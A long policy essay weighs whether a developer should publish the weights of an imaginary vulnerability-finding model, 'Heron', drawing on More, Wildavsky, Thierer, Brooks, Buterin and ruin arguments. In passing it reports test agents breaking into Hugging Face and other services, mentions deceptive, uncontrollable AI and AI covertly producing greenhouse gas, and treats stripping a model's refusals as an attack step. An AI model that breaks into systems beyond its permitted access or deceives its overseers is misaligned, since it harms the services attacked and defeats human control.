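The burden of proof falls on the regulator. If neither side produces evidence beyond the test scores, the company may publish the weights. The company's own security team would probably bear the same burden if it proposed the delay. More addresses everyone who considers "whether and how to develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology, and in a journal article he counts pressure from ethical investment funds as a type of regulation. But the company is free to withhold the weights, because the principle protects it against a ban without giving the hospitals any right to them.

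*Objective methods* would slow the company down. It gains users and attention from a release, so its staff have a stake in the decision. More recommends review panels, published forecasting procedures and a devil's advocate. For Heron, the company might hire outside testers and ask one of them to make the strongest case that release would end in disaster. This could take weeks or months. Uploading the weights on the day training finished would violate More's principle.

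*Comprehensiveness* requires the regulator to count what the hospitals would lose during the year, and the risk that they would use a worse foreign model instead. The relevant loss is the difference between having the weights and having the API. This is small for a hospital that is allowed to send its code to the company, but a hospital that isn't allowed to do so loses the whole benefit by waiting. Because More also wants estimates to include indirect effects and interactions, the company has to consider what happens if attackers connect Heron to other hacking tools.

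*Openness* and *respect for tradeoffs* are difficult to apply because the people who choose to download Heron aren't the people attackers might harm with it. In the 2013 chapter, More recommends warnings instead of bans, such as for a drug that causes birth defects but may greatly benefit people who aren't pregnant. Each patient can read the warning and decide whether to take the drug. A hospital can likewise decide whether to install Heron, but its patients can't decide whether a criminal on another continent installs it. More's requirement to consider all affected parties covers these patients, though he doesn't explain how a company could consult people in dozens of countries.

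*Equal treatment of natural and technological risks* has little bearing on software, where there are no natural hazards like floods or epidemics. It would matter more for a biology model. If the model could help laboratories prepare for a natural epidemic, a regulator would have to count deaths from that epidemic the same as deaths from a pathogen that someone made with the model's help.

### Proven threats and permanent effects

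More's priority rules about evidence favour publishing Heron, while those about permanence favour caution. Criminals already attack hospitals through faults in old software, a proven and immediate threat that Heron would help to reduce. An attack that succeeds only because of Heron is still hypothetical. Since More puts proven threats before hypothetical ones, the company has a good argument for publishing.

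But he also gives priority to "irreversible or persistent impacts over transient impacts". This applies to impacts, so the company's inability to recall the weights is not enough by itself. In the 2013 chapter he complains that supporters of precaution don't explain irreversibility, and says that an irreversible change may not be substantial. GPT-2 is an example of this. Heron is different if it gives attackers an ability that they keep until defenders repair the weak systems. That effect could last for years, which would make it persistent, and if an attack kills patients, their deaths are irreversible.

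More doesn't explain how to resolve this conflict. The 2005 text lists the priorities by letter, with proven threats at (d) and irreversible effects at (e). If the letters are a strict ranking, the proven threat takes priority and the company publishes. In 2013 he listed the same considerations without letters, which makes a strict ranking harder to defend. In the 2005 text, the priorities also apply to choices among measures for reducing side effects, so they may not settle whether to restrict Heron at all.

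More wants decision-makers to find the measure with the highest expected value by putting more certain threats before less certain ones, but this method can also select a measure with a lower expected value. Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. Repairing old billing software would prevent $50 million of fraud that is sure to occur. Holding Heron back would remove a 1 per cent chance of an attack costing $10 billion, which gives it an expected value of 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million. That is twice the value of the software repair, but More's method favours the repair because the fraud is certain. In the real decision, nobody has a reliable figure for how much holding Heron back would reduce the chance of an attack.

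*Proportionality* is the greatest obstacle for the regulator, because More allows restrictions only when the harm has "both significant probability and severity". He doesn't define "significant". If it means a fixed level, such as 5 per cent, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths would never justify a restriction, although the expected loss is a thousand lives. If a smaller probability counts as significant when the harm is graver, the regulator may consider restricting a model with a remote chance of causing catastrophe. On that reading, More's principle is much closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It still differs from Taleb (2014), who would make developers prove safety where the harm could be systemic and ruinous.

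Once a harm passes the test, More would discount it if people can adapt to it. He would discount it heavily for software firms that can use Heron to repair their products within weeks, but much less for hospitals with old equipment. The restriction must then be proportionate and, in the 2013 version, as narrow as possible while remaining effective. Suppose outside testers found that Heron broke into eighteen of the twenty networks, and most experts expected a major attack within a year of publication. The regulator could then defend keeping Heron behind an API for a year, but a permanent ban would be much harder to justify.

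*Later review* suits a restriction better than a release. The regulator can lift its one-year hold after six months if the danger looks small, but if the company reconsiders its decision to publish after six months, it can only change what it does with its next model. Taking this component seriously therefore gives some reason to prefer choices that can still be revised. More doesn't draw that conclusion, and delay also does permanent harm if a hospital suffers an attack that Heron would have prevented.

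In the 2013 chapter, More states that greater uncertainty gives less justification for "major policy changes". This is an argument against passing a law on releases where none exists, but also against abolishing a licence requirement where there already is one. It favours the status quo in both cases, which is awkward for More because he accuses the precautionary principle of doing the same.

Given the original test results, nine networks against six, More's principle supports publication after outside checks, because the regulator bears the burden of proof and can't show that a serious attack is significantly probable. The regulator can argue for delay on the grounds that the effects persist, but More's wording doesn't clearly make that argument sufficient.

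### Kelly's variant and the need for continuing control

Kevin Kelly, an American writer on technology, reduced More's ten components to five of his own in *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, a post on his blog The Technium. He begins by arguing that a laboratory can reveal an invention's immediate effects, but that some effects appear only when huge numbers of people use it. Early critics of the car worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, but pollution and traffic jams came with mass ownership. Kelly concludes that nobody can prove a technology safe. He recommends trying it immediately and continuing to test it for as long as it exists.

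This argument supports wide use more clearly than it supports publishing weights. If ten million people used Heron through an API, the company would see many effects of mass use while it could still respond. Only publication can reveal what outsiders do when they retrain the weights or combine them with other models, but by the time the company learned of a dangerous combination, it could no longer withdraw the model.

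Kelly's remedies depend on somebody keeping control of the technology. For *continuous assessment* of Heron, the company would have to rely on reports of attacks and on the altered copies that people share in public. *Redirection* means finding a better use for a harmful technology instead of banning it. Kelly would stop farmers spraying the insecticide DDT on crops but keep it for fighting malaria in houses. A government can do this because factories have to make DDT and users have to keep buying it, whereas someone with a copy of Heron never needs a new supply.

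He replies that bans don't work either. He reviewed past attempts to prohibit technologies and found that most merely displaced them, as bans on genetically modified crops moved the crops to other continents. If one country's regulator stops Heron, a developer elsewhere may publish something equivalent. This objection is serious for a permanent national ban but weaker for a short delay, because a rival needs time to catch up and software firms can use that time to repair their products.

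Kelly also recommends imagining what would happen if everyone had the technology for free. This scenario is hypothetical for most inventions, but releasing open weights comes close to making it real. The company would have to imagine every hospital and every criminal gang having Heron at the same time. Kelly uses such forecasts to prepare for the later steps, not to decide whether to proceed. Most of those steps are no longer available with open weights, so the decision has to depend more on the forecast.

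### Fuller and Lipinska on risk-taking with compensation

Like More in 2013, Kelly wants quick compensation for actual damage. Compensation matters even more to the sociologist Steve Fuller and the lawyer Veronika Lipinska, whose 2014 book *The Proactionary Imperative* defended risk-taking as valuable in itself. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, some critics of precaution want governments to reverse the usual order and put promoting humanity ahead of protecting it.

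Holbrook and Briggle describe the "proactionary welfare state" that Fuller proposed in his earlier work. It would reward citizens for taking risks and protect them when those risks turn out badly. The state would be in charge of risk-taking, because Fuller expects companies to care more about profit than about human potential. He admires people who can turn a crisis into an opportunity to learn, even a crisis they caused themselves.

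Fuller associates precaution with preventing the worst outcome and proaction with pursuing the best opportunity. Decision theorists call the extreme forms of these attitudes *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and *maximax*, which means choosing the option whose best outcome is best. Under maximax, the company would publish Heron if the best conceivable result of publishing beat that of waiting, however likely an attack was. Anyone who favours risk this strongly needs a convincing way to look after the people who lose. More doesn't go as far as maximax, since he wants decision-makers to consider probabilities and costs.

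Within one country, a welfare state might provide compensation, because citizens share the gains from new technology, vote on how much risk to accept, and pay taxes to support those it harms. Suppose instead that an American company publishes the open-weight model Heron, and a criminal gang in another country uses it to shut down a hospital in Kenya. The hospital's patients have no vote in the United States and no claim on its budget, and no payment could compensate any who died. The hospital would also struggle to prove that the gang used Heron rather than another open model, because nobody logged the requests.

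An international fund could solve part of the problem. Developers might pay into it before each release, and victims might receive compensation without having to show which model the attackers used. The hospital could then recover its costs, at least after a small attack. But if the fund held $200 million and a wave of attacks did $5 billion of damage, the victims would receive four cents for each dollar they lost. Setting the payments high enough would require an estimate of the probability and size of the losses, and no such estimate is available.

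The strangers can gain as well as lose, because Kenyan hospitals can download Heron too. This is a real advantage over a product that only rich hospitals can afford. But the hospitals that gain may not be the ones that lose, and the developer asked none of them. A state or fund that had to pay for disasters would want to inspect models before release and might refuse to cover the most dangerous ones. If governments took compensation seriously, Fuller and Lipinska's approach could therefore be stricter on developers than More's.

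### Wood's objections and More's reply

The futurist David Wood shares many of More's hopes for AI. *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023) responded to an essay in which More set the existential opportunity of AI against its existential risk. Wood thought More had offered a false choice between stopping AI and hurrying towards its benefits. He preferred to continue while taking time to find a safe route.

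More and Wood also disagreed about how to calculate the chance of disaster. More's essay included a list, taken from the writer Rohit Krishnan, of eight conditions that would all have to hold before AI caused a catastrophe, such as the AI being uncontrollable and deceptive. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance, multiplying the probabilities would give a chance of all eight holding of 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 per cent. Wood objected that AI can fail in many different ways, such as through design flaws or hacking, so the probabilities of the separate failures add up.

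Both operations have a place in a release decision. For a particular attack with Heron to succeed, somebody has to strip the refusals, choose a target, get enough help from the model and defeat the defences. If the chances of these steps are 100, 50, 20 and 30 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded, the attack has a 3 per cent chance of success. If there are ten such attacks on different targets, and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. They are probably not fully independent, because they will all tend to fail together if Heron is bad at hacking. Still, a regulator that examines only one attack may consider the harm too improbable to justify restrictions, even though the combined risk may be significant.

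In a comment on Wood's post, More conceded part of this point. He had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities, and he agreed that Wood's approach "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks. But he maintained that his list of obstacles was mostly appropriate to the specific scenario in which AI destroys humanity.

Wood also argued that regulation should depend on the scale of a possible failure. He sees merit in letting local failures happen and learning from them, but wants responsible development from the start where failure could bring global ruin. Heron is an awkward case for this distinction because its developer may be unable to correct the cause of even a local harm. If attackers use Heron against one hospital, the hospital can recover and the company can learn from the attack, but the company can't withdraw the attackers' copy.

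More denied that he opposed caution. He said the proactionary principle starts by presuming in favour of freedom and then helps people choose "the most reasonable level of cautionary measures". His essay had recommended holding AI's creators and users responsible through existing liability law, with insurance and other compensation schemes. He mainly wanted to avoid a central department of AI, because he thinks such agencies have bad incentives and fall under the influence of the companies they regulate.

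More lists product recall as one remedy. A carmaker can ask owners to return a model with faulty brakes, and most owners have a reason to cooperate. Heron's developer can ask users to delete their copies, but criminals have good reason to keep theirs. Insurance would still work to some extent, because an insurer could refuse to cover the company unless it tested the model properly. A company that strictly followed More's advice on recall might even keep Heron behind an API, where it could withdraw the model.

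### The two principles on one scale

Holbrook and Briggle argue that the precautionary and proactionary principles differ in degree. They imagine a scale of how much people should know before they act, running from complete knowledge, which would mean never acting, to none. Nobody seriously defends either extreme. Max More wants some evidence before action, and supporters of precaution accept some uncertainty, so they could reach similar decisions about a particular technology.

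More once compared innovation to a garden in which people should let many flowers bloom, inspect them for infestation and weed where necessary. Holbrook and Briggle add that supporters of precaution inspect the seeds before planting, while More prefers to inspect the flowers. The difference may be small for a closed model, since the developer can correct or withdraw it at any time. Publishing weights is more like planting something that spreads beyond the garden. Even a gardener who prefers to inspect flowers might examine those seeds first, so some technologies can move a supporter of More's principle toward precaution.

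Holbrook and Briggle also warn that people can use either principle to justify what they already want. For an environmentalist, the worst outcome of drilling for gas may be pollution, while for an investor it may be a poor return, and both can call their conclusions precautionary. Similarly, someone who fears terrorists can call for closed models as a precaution, and someone who fears that a few companies will gain too much power can call for open ones. Holbrook and Briggle conclude that principles can guide a discussion but can't be used as procedures for reaching an answer.

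They would also discuss the *burden of risk* instead of the burden of proof, which means deciding who must reduce the uncertainty, who will bear which possible harms, and who will limit the damage. For Heron, the company could pay for outside tests, and hospitals with old equipment could get API access to the model six months before publication so that they could repair their systems. This is more useful than arguing about which principle to adopt, because it might produce a plan that both the company and the regulator accept.

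But it doesn't remove the need for a default. Suppose the tests remain inconclusive after six months and the hospitals have repaired only half their systems. The company still wants to publish, and the regulator still objects. Holbrook and Briggle would have them weigh the risks of acting and not acting, and choose the course most likely to limit both. If the two sides weigh those risks differently, they need a rule for whose view prevails, and that rule is in effect a burden of proof.

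### More on AI in 2025 and 2026

More does not appear to have taken a position on open weights. No version of his principle mentions them, and neither does his reply to Wood. His newsletter posts in 2025 included *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* and *The Non-Singular Singularity*, but none of his post titles up to September that year refers to releasing models. His general views on AI are therefore only indirect evidence of what he would think of a case like Heron.

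On 9 January 2026, More debated the future of AI with Natasha Vita-More, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky at an event hosted by the transhumanist organisation Humanity+. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods will kill everybody, while More stressed the danger of not using artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. He argued that everyone is dying of ageing and that such an AI could help prevent it. This account comes from Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author openly sides with the transhumanists. Neither it nor the unsigned summary in Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) reports any discussion of open weights.

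More's point about ageing supports building powerful AI, but only weakly supports publishing its weights. A company could use a closed model to search for treatments, or let medical researchers use it through an API. Open weights would also let laboratories contribute if they need to retrain the model or keep patient data on their own machines. Their contribution might be large, but a defender of release has to argue for that separately.

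If the unsigned summary is accurate, Sandberg drew a distinction that bears more directly on Heron. He said that nuclear weapons require control from above, whereas antivirus companies and friendly hackers can organise a defence against computer viruses without central direction. He thought AI might lie somewhere in between. A model that mainly finds software faults seems closer to the virus case, and a model that helps people make pathogens may be closer to the nuclear one. If so, the presumption in favour of release would be easier to defend for some models than for others.

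According to the same summary, More also warned that only an authoritarian world government could prevent the development of AI, and that such a government would be an existential threat to freedom. The warning has some force against a permanent worldwide ban on open weights, since enforcing it might require governments to watch what people store and run on their own computers. The regulator in the Heron case would only need to supervise one known company for one year, before anyone else had a copy.

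## The libertarian case for permission by default and learning by trial and error

More's principle tells a regulator who has to prove what. It says less about why a society that tries things first should end up safer than one that checks them first. Aaron Wildavsky, whose principle of resilience Sunstein rejected, and the policy analyst Adam Thierer have an answer, which is that requiring permission is itself dangerous:

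1. People can't foresee most of what a new technology will do, so most knowledge about its safety comes from using it.
2. A rule that requires permission in advance stops people using the technology until someone shows that it is safe.
3. The rule therefore also stops the learning that would have made the technology safe.
4. Meanwhile, older hazards that the technology would have reduced go on causing harm.
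5. People should therefore be free to use it and correct mistakes as they appear, unless there is strong evidence of serious harm.

Sunstein's paralysis argument shows only that both permission and prohibition carry risks. Wildavsky and Thierer go further and favor permission because, they argue, it produces knowledge that prohibition does not.

### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky compared two strategies. *Anticipation* means preventing harm, usually through central control over what people may try. *Resilience* means learning from harm after it happens and recovering in better shape.

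Anticipation requires officials to know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse, as Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety*. Resilience requires general resources, such as money, skills and good communications, that people can use against problems they didn't predict. A hospital with reliable backups and staff who can work on paper will cope with a cyberattack whether the attacker used an open model, a closed model or no model. It will also cope better with a flood. Wealth therefore protects people, and the article cites an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

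The sociologist James Short (1990) reviewed the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* and set out its three premises. The first is that nobody can be certain of the effects of an action. The second is that the same objects and actions produce both safety and harm, so banning the harm also removes some safety. The third is that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail, as when one company goes bankrupt and its competitors learn from the mistake.

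Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. Open-weight releases mostly don't meet both conditions, because nobody can predict well what harm will follow.

Wildavsky also argued that society keeps getting safer even as new hazards appear, so the benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers. Short replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered. He added that governments improved health partly by monitoring it, which is a more anticipatory approach than Wildavsky's preferences seem to allow. The historical record therefore supports a mixture of anticipation and resilience better than resilience alone.

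### Thierer's permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) turned this reasoning into a policy default. Permissionless innovation means that people may generally experiment with new technologies and business models without first asking officials, and that those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof.

His main example is the internet. Its rules prohibited commercial use until 1989, and a 1982 handbook warned MIT students that sending commercial email over its predecessor, the ARPAnet, was illegal. The people who made these rules probably had good intentions and couldn't imagine online shops or search engines. Nobody at the time could have listed what the rules were preventing, so nobody complained about it. Thierer makes a similar point about transport in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, where he says that early planes, trains and cars were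 very risky and became safer only because engineers learned from failures.

Thierer allows an exception for serious harm, but he words it in two ways. In the preface, he requires a "compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society. A few pages later, he asks for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm". The difference hardly matters for most products, because a regulator can act after the first injuries. It is decisive for model weights, because a regulator could use alarming test results to make a compelling case before publication, but could get evidence of actual harm from publication only after others had copies.

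The investor Marc Andreessen published a more combative version of this case in October 2023, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which names the precautionary principle as an enemy. His firm invests in AI companies and would gain from the policy he recommends. That doesn't make him wrong, but the manifesto expresses enthusiasm for technology more than it argues for that policy.

### Open models and dependence on a few companies

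Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who formerly led public policy at Stability AI, applied the argument to model weights in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He noticed that companies were settling on publishing weaker models and keeping their strongest closed. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than existing closed models, and released the closed GPT-5 two days later. Meta delayed its largest open model and cited new safety concerns about its most capable systems.

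Brooks would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at lower cost. He also wants regulators to consider how confident they are in an estimate, as well as the probability and size of the harm. He is right that a guess deserves less trust than a measurement, but a risk can be high even when the estimate of it is uncertain. If two equally credible experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1 and 10 per cent, their average is about 5 per cent, higher than a well-established risk of 1 per cent.

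Brooks worries more about what he calls digital feudalism, in which workers, small businesses and public agencies depend on AI but must rent it from a handful of companies. They couldn't check a closed model for hidden faults before relying on it, or adapt it freely. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models, a sign of the demand for adaptation. Brooks adds that licensing and liability rules can favour closed companies even when they apply to everyone, because a company that controls its model can comply more easily.

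Others extend the argument to science and politics. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that research won't be open if the best scientists can work at the frontier only by joining a few secretive laboratories. The Cato Institute worries that top-down control of AI could let governments, as well as companies, interfere with access to information. A government can pressure three companies far more easily than everyone who has a copy of a model.

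This is a strong argument for having capable open models, but it doesn't follow that developers must publish every model immediately. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that open models are about six months behind closed ones and expects the gap to stay that size. A business that waits six months for an open equivalent is much less dependent than one that waits ten years. Publication doesn't end dependence either, because a hospital can keep the weights it has but still needs someone to publish the next model. Brooks concedes that only a few well-funded companies may be able to train frontier models, and that these companies may attach restrictions to their models or stop sharing them.

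Brooks also accepts more precaution than his title suggests. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to get independent evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and document a decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. Bad results wouldn't automatically stop a release. If evaluators found that a model helps with a dangerous laboratory technique but disagreed about how much, the company would have to address the finding in writing and could then release the model.

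### The unreliability of catastrophe forecasts

People who want to restrict open models often cite forecasts of disaster, but those forecasts vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent. In another study, 89 experts and people with good forecasting records put the chance of AI causing extinction by the end of this century at 0.38 per cent. The difference between the questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

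A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that such numbers look more precise than they are, and that analysts should examine the actual paths to catastrophe instead. It discusses a 2025 RAND study, which concluded that nuclear war could not cause extinction because there are too few warheads, but that AI plausibly could by secretly producing enough greenhouse gas. The essay objects that an AI able to take over so much industry could presumably build more warheads too. It still grants that criminals and governments can do terrible damage with AI, which is the danger most relevant to open weights.

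According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that blocked a model's release because someone guessed there was a 10 per cent chance of extinction would have trouble justifying blocking it to the people who wanted the model.

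Unreliable forecasts weaken the case for restriction, but they don't show that release is safe, because we can't be confident the danger is small if nobody can estimate it. The forecasts also concern AI in general, so even a reliable one wouldn't show how much danger releasing a particular model's weights would add.

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it couldn't, and the first test took place three years later. The article uses this episode as a lesson in demanding evidence for alarming claims. The episode also shows the limits of trial and error, because the physicists did the calculation before the test.

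*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters that range from killing a thousand people to killing a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller disasters and may learn from them about the larger ones. This is Wildavsky's method applied to forecasting, but it helps only if small disasters come first.

### The objection to a veto before publication

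American courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance. Courts haven't settled how far model weights count as speech, but the reasons for distrusting such orders apply to weights either way. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that weapon-making instructions have long appeared in books and online videos, and doubts that regulating such speech is constitutional.

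A veto restrains everyone because of what a few might do. If a regulator blocks Heron, the imaginary model that finds faults in old software, thousands of hospitals and water companies lose it so that some criminals can't have it. Criminal law, by contrast, normally punishes only the person who breaks into the hospital. The comparison is weaker for a very dangerous model, because one person misusing it could do more harm than all the lawful users gain.

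Whoever holds the veto may also serve the wrong people. Thierer (2022) complains in *Why Innovation Matters and How to Get More of It* of rules that established industries have rigged to keep out competitors. Brooks says OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for developer licensing and export controls on frontier models, which a company selling closed models could satisfy more easily than its open competitors. The two companies may sincerely believe in the danger, but a regulator that relied on them for expertise would hear mostly from one side.

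Finally, the regulator may never discover that it has blocked a safe model. If it approves a dangerous one, the victims will complain, but the hospitals never find out which attacks a blocked model would have prevented. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore block too much. A time limit, written reasons and a right of appeal would help with this and with regulatory capture, but much less if the regulator could renew the hold indefinitely.

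People exposed to the risk can reply that they weren't consulted either. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that those who bear most of the risk from AI aren't the ones making the decisions, and compared technology executives with bankers before the 2008 crisis. Özcan and colleagues make the same complaint about open weights. This reply is awkward for libertarians because they usually hold that people aren't free to harm others without their consent.

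Wildavsky's theory makes the difficulty worse. He wanted parts of a system to take risks so that the whole would become safer, and he judged the result by total benefits and harms. Short objected that this ignores fairness, and that vague benefits to society are unlikely to reassure people "whose lives may be affected adversely by the errors of others". If attackers use Heron to shut down a hospital and software companies learn from the attack, the lesson protects other people but not the patients who were already harmed.

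But requiring consent from everyone would go too far. Drivers don't ask every pedestrian for permission, and a patient who dies because a regulator withheld a useful model hasn't consented to that decision either. The people at risk can reasonably demand that someone limit the danger and pay for the damage. Whether a libertarian can meet these demands therefore depends on how well people can learn from accidents and whether the law can make those responsible pay.

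### Learning from copies that nobody can recall

Air travel shows how well trial and error can work. After a crash, investigators recover the wreckage and identify the faulty part, and the authorities can ground every aircraft of that type until the airlines replace the part. Although the passengers die, the industry survives and later flights are safer.

With open weights, even finding the cause of an incident may be hard. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and several other services during a test in July 2026. The Cato Institute wrongly attributes the attack on Hugging Face to Claude. OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, even though it was testing its own model on systems it could monitor. A company whose published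 weights criminals are running on private computers would see much less.

The developer also can't withdraw copies of the model that others have downloaded. Thierer's comparison with planes and cars is weakest here, because engineers made those machines safer by changing them.

Resilience in Wildavsky's sense doesn't always require a recall, though, because software repairs and other outside defences can make old weights less dangerous. Brooks relies on these defences too, but they work better against some harms than others. *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes human bodies as a "roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". Vaccines can protect people against a new pathogen somewhat as updates protect software, but they take time to make and distribute.

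The size of the trial also matters. Wildavsky thought "one must sample the unknown in small doses", so that people keep their ability to deal with surprises. A developer that publishes weights makes the full model available to the whole world on the same day. A staged release follows his advice more closely, because the developer can stop after a bad result. A series of open models, each only slightly more capable than the last, also comes fairly close. As long as open models trail closed ones, people can learn from the closed ones first. According to the forum post, a lag of a year or two would be preferable, so that the world can evaluate the big risks and prepare for them.

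Wildavsky also relied on redundancy, or backups that take over when one part fails. Short points out that this works only if the failures are independent. If 10,000 hospitals use tools built on the same open model, one flaw may affect them all at once. The same is true if they all use one company's closed model, but that company can repair its model for all of them.

All of this assumes that people will be able to learn from the first serious error. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, considered a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe. They wrote that people in that situation would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they couldn't recover. If a model could plausibly help someone cause a disaster of that kind, Wildavsky's reasoning doesn't support publishing it to see what happens.

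### Liability as a substitute for permission

Liability can control risk without giving anyone a veto. Anyone may act, but whoever causes damage must pay for it, so careful companies save money and victims receive compensation. Under the ordinary *negligence* standard, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. That is hard for a jury to judge when researchers disagree about what reasonable care with an AI model involves.

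Porcaro proposes *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts already apply this standard to activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain seriously dangerous even when everyone takes proper care. He thinks advanced AI qualifies because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. The hosting provider and the user might be *jointly and severally* liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from either. Porcaro admits that such a case would be hard to win, since courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm and not to stolen data.

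The proposal suits closed models better than open ones. If a criminal attacks a hospital through a company's service, the hospital can sue the company. If the criminal runs downloaded weights at home, there is no separate host to sue, and Porcaro doesn't mention the developer that published the weights. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* likewise makes whoever runs the model responsible, including a private person running an open one. But a victim has to find that person, who may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money.

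A legislature could make the publisher of the weights liable as well. The publisher is easy to find, but a catastrophe may cost far more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion is about to publish a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and a $100 million safeguard would remove the danger. The safeguard is worth 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million to the public. But the developer can't lose more than its $2 billion, so the safeguard reduces its expected payments by only 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million. A developer that considers only its own money won't buy the safeguard, even under strict liability.

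Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. A law might require $50 billion of cover before publication, and the insurer would want to see the safeguard. But if no insurer offered that much, the company couldn't publish, and insurers would have the veto that libertarians wanted to avoid.

Critics of precaution disagree among themselves about liability. Wildavsky opposed the spread of strict liability because he thought it made accident law work like regulation. Companies kept useful products off the market, and small towns couldn't afford insurance. Brooks objects to making developers pay when other people modify or misuse their models, since open developers can't control what those people do. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but if the law can neither delay a release nor make its publisher pay, and whoever misused the model has disappeared, nobody with money has a legal reason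 to prevent the harm.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports fast technological progress but doesn't want all technologies to progress equally fast. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls his position decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He favours technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help people attack, provided they don't give more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters, cheap tests for new viruses and more secure software.

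He thinks decentralisation and defence depend on each other. Where attack is easier than defence, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent control by promising protection. Central control for safety is also dangerous, because the centre may be the source of the risk. He mentions the possibility that government-funded virus research caused the Covid pandemic. He is therefore sympathetic to open models, but he has a reason for caution that is not part of Thierer's general default.

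Sorting technologies into defensive and offensive ones is hard when one model can be used for both. Heron helps a hospital repair its software and helps a criminal break into it, so Buterin would have to ask which use benefits more, and the answer could change with how quickly hospitals install repairs. Publishing Heron may favour defence if most hospitals can install them within a week, but may favour attack if they need two years. In that case, funding repairs to hospital systems would accelerate defence more than releasing another open model.

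Buterin prefers liability to most other regulation and would place much of it on users, because they decide what to do with a model. He accepts that some users can't pay, and considers making developers and the companies that offer models as a service liable too. He isn't very worried that this would work badly for open models, since he expects the most powerful models to be closed. But if open models trail closed ones by only six months, a dangerous ability may soon reach people whom nobody can sue.

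He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable, so that they have a reason to secure it. A bank could respond by improving its defences, but a poor hospital might have to pay damages for an attack it couldn't afford to prevent, like the small towns Wildavsky worried about.

If liability proved insufficient, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies signed a weekly approval, which would cover either all the chips or none. Consumer computers wouldn't need this approval. The switch would stop open models running on industrial chips in data centres, restoring some of the control developers lose when they publish weights. Smaller models would still run on laptops. Hospitals and security companies using the same chips for defence would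 also lose the use of them.

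## The case for strong precaution when the worst outcome is ruin

People can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors. *Ruin* is a loss so large that recovery and further learning are impossible. Wildavsky accepted this limit when he made an exception for difficulties from which people can't recover, and Wood took a similar view of global ruin. Other writers think this exception should govern the most powerful technologies. When an activity threatens ruin, they would require the people behind it to show that it is safe, even if disaster is unlikely or its likelihood is unknown.

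### Why ruin differs from other losses

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a regulator multiplies each possible gain and loss by its probability and compares the totals. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that this method is acceptable for local, recoverable harm but not for harm that can spread through a whole system and permanently destroy it.

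Advocates of strong precaution compare ruin to a gambler losing his entire fortune and being unable to return to the game. Suppose he can bet everything he owns, with a 90 per cent chance of tripling his money and a 10 per cent chance of losing it all. On average, each round multiplies his money by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so a cost-benefit analysis favours playing. But if he plays twenty rounds, he has only a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of having any money left. The average is high because a few players would become enormously rich, and he will probably not be one of them. Humanity has only one civilisation to risk, so a high average outcome offers little reassurance.

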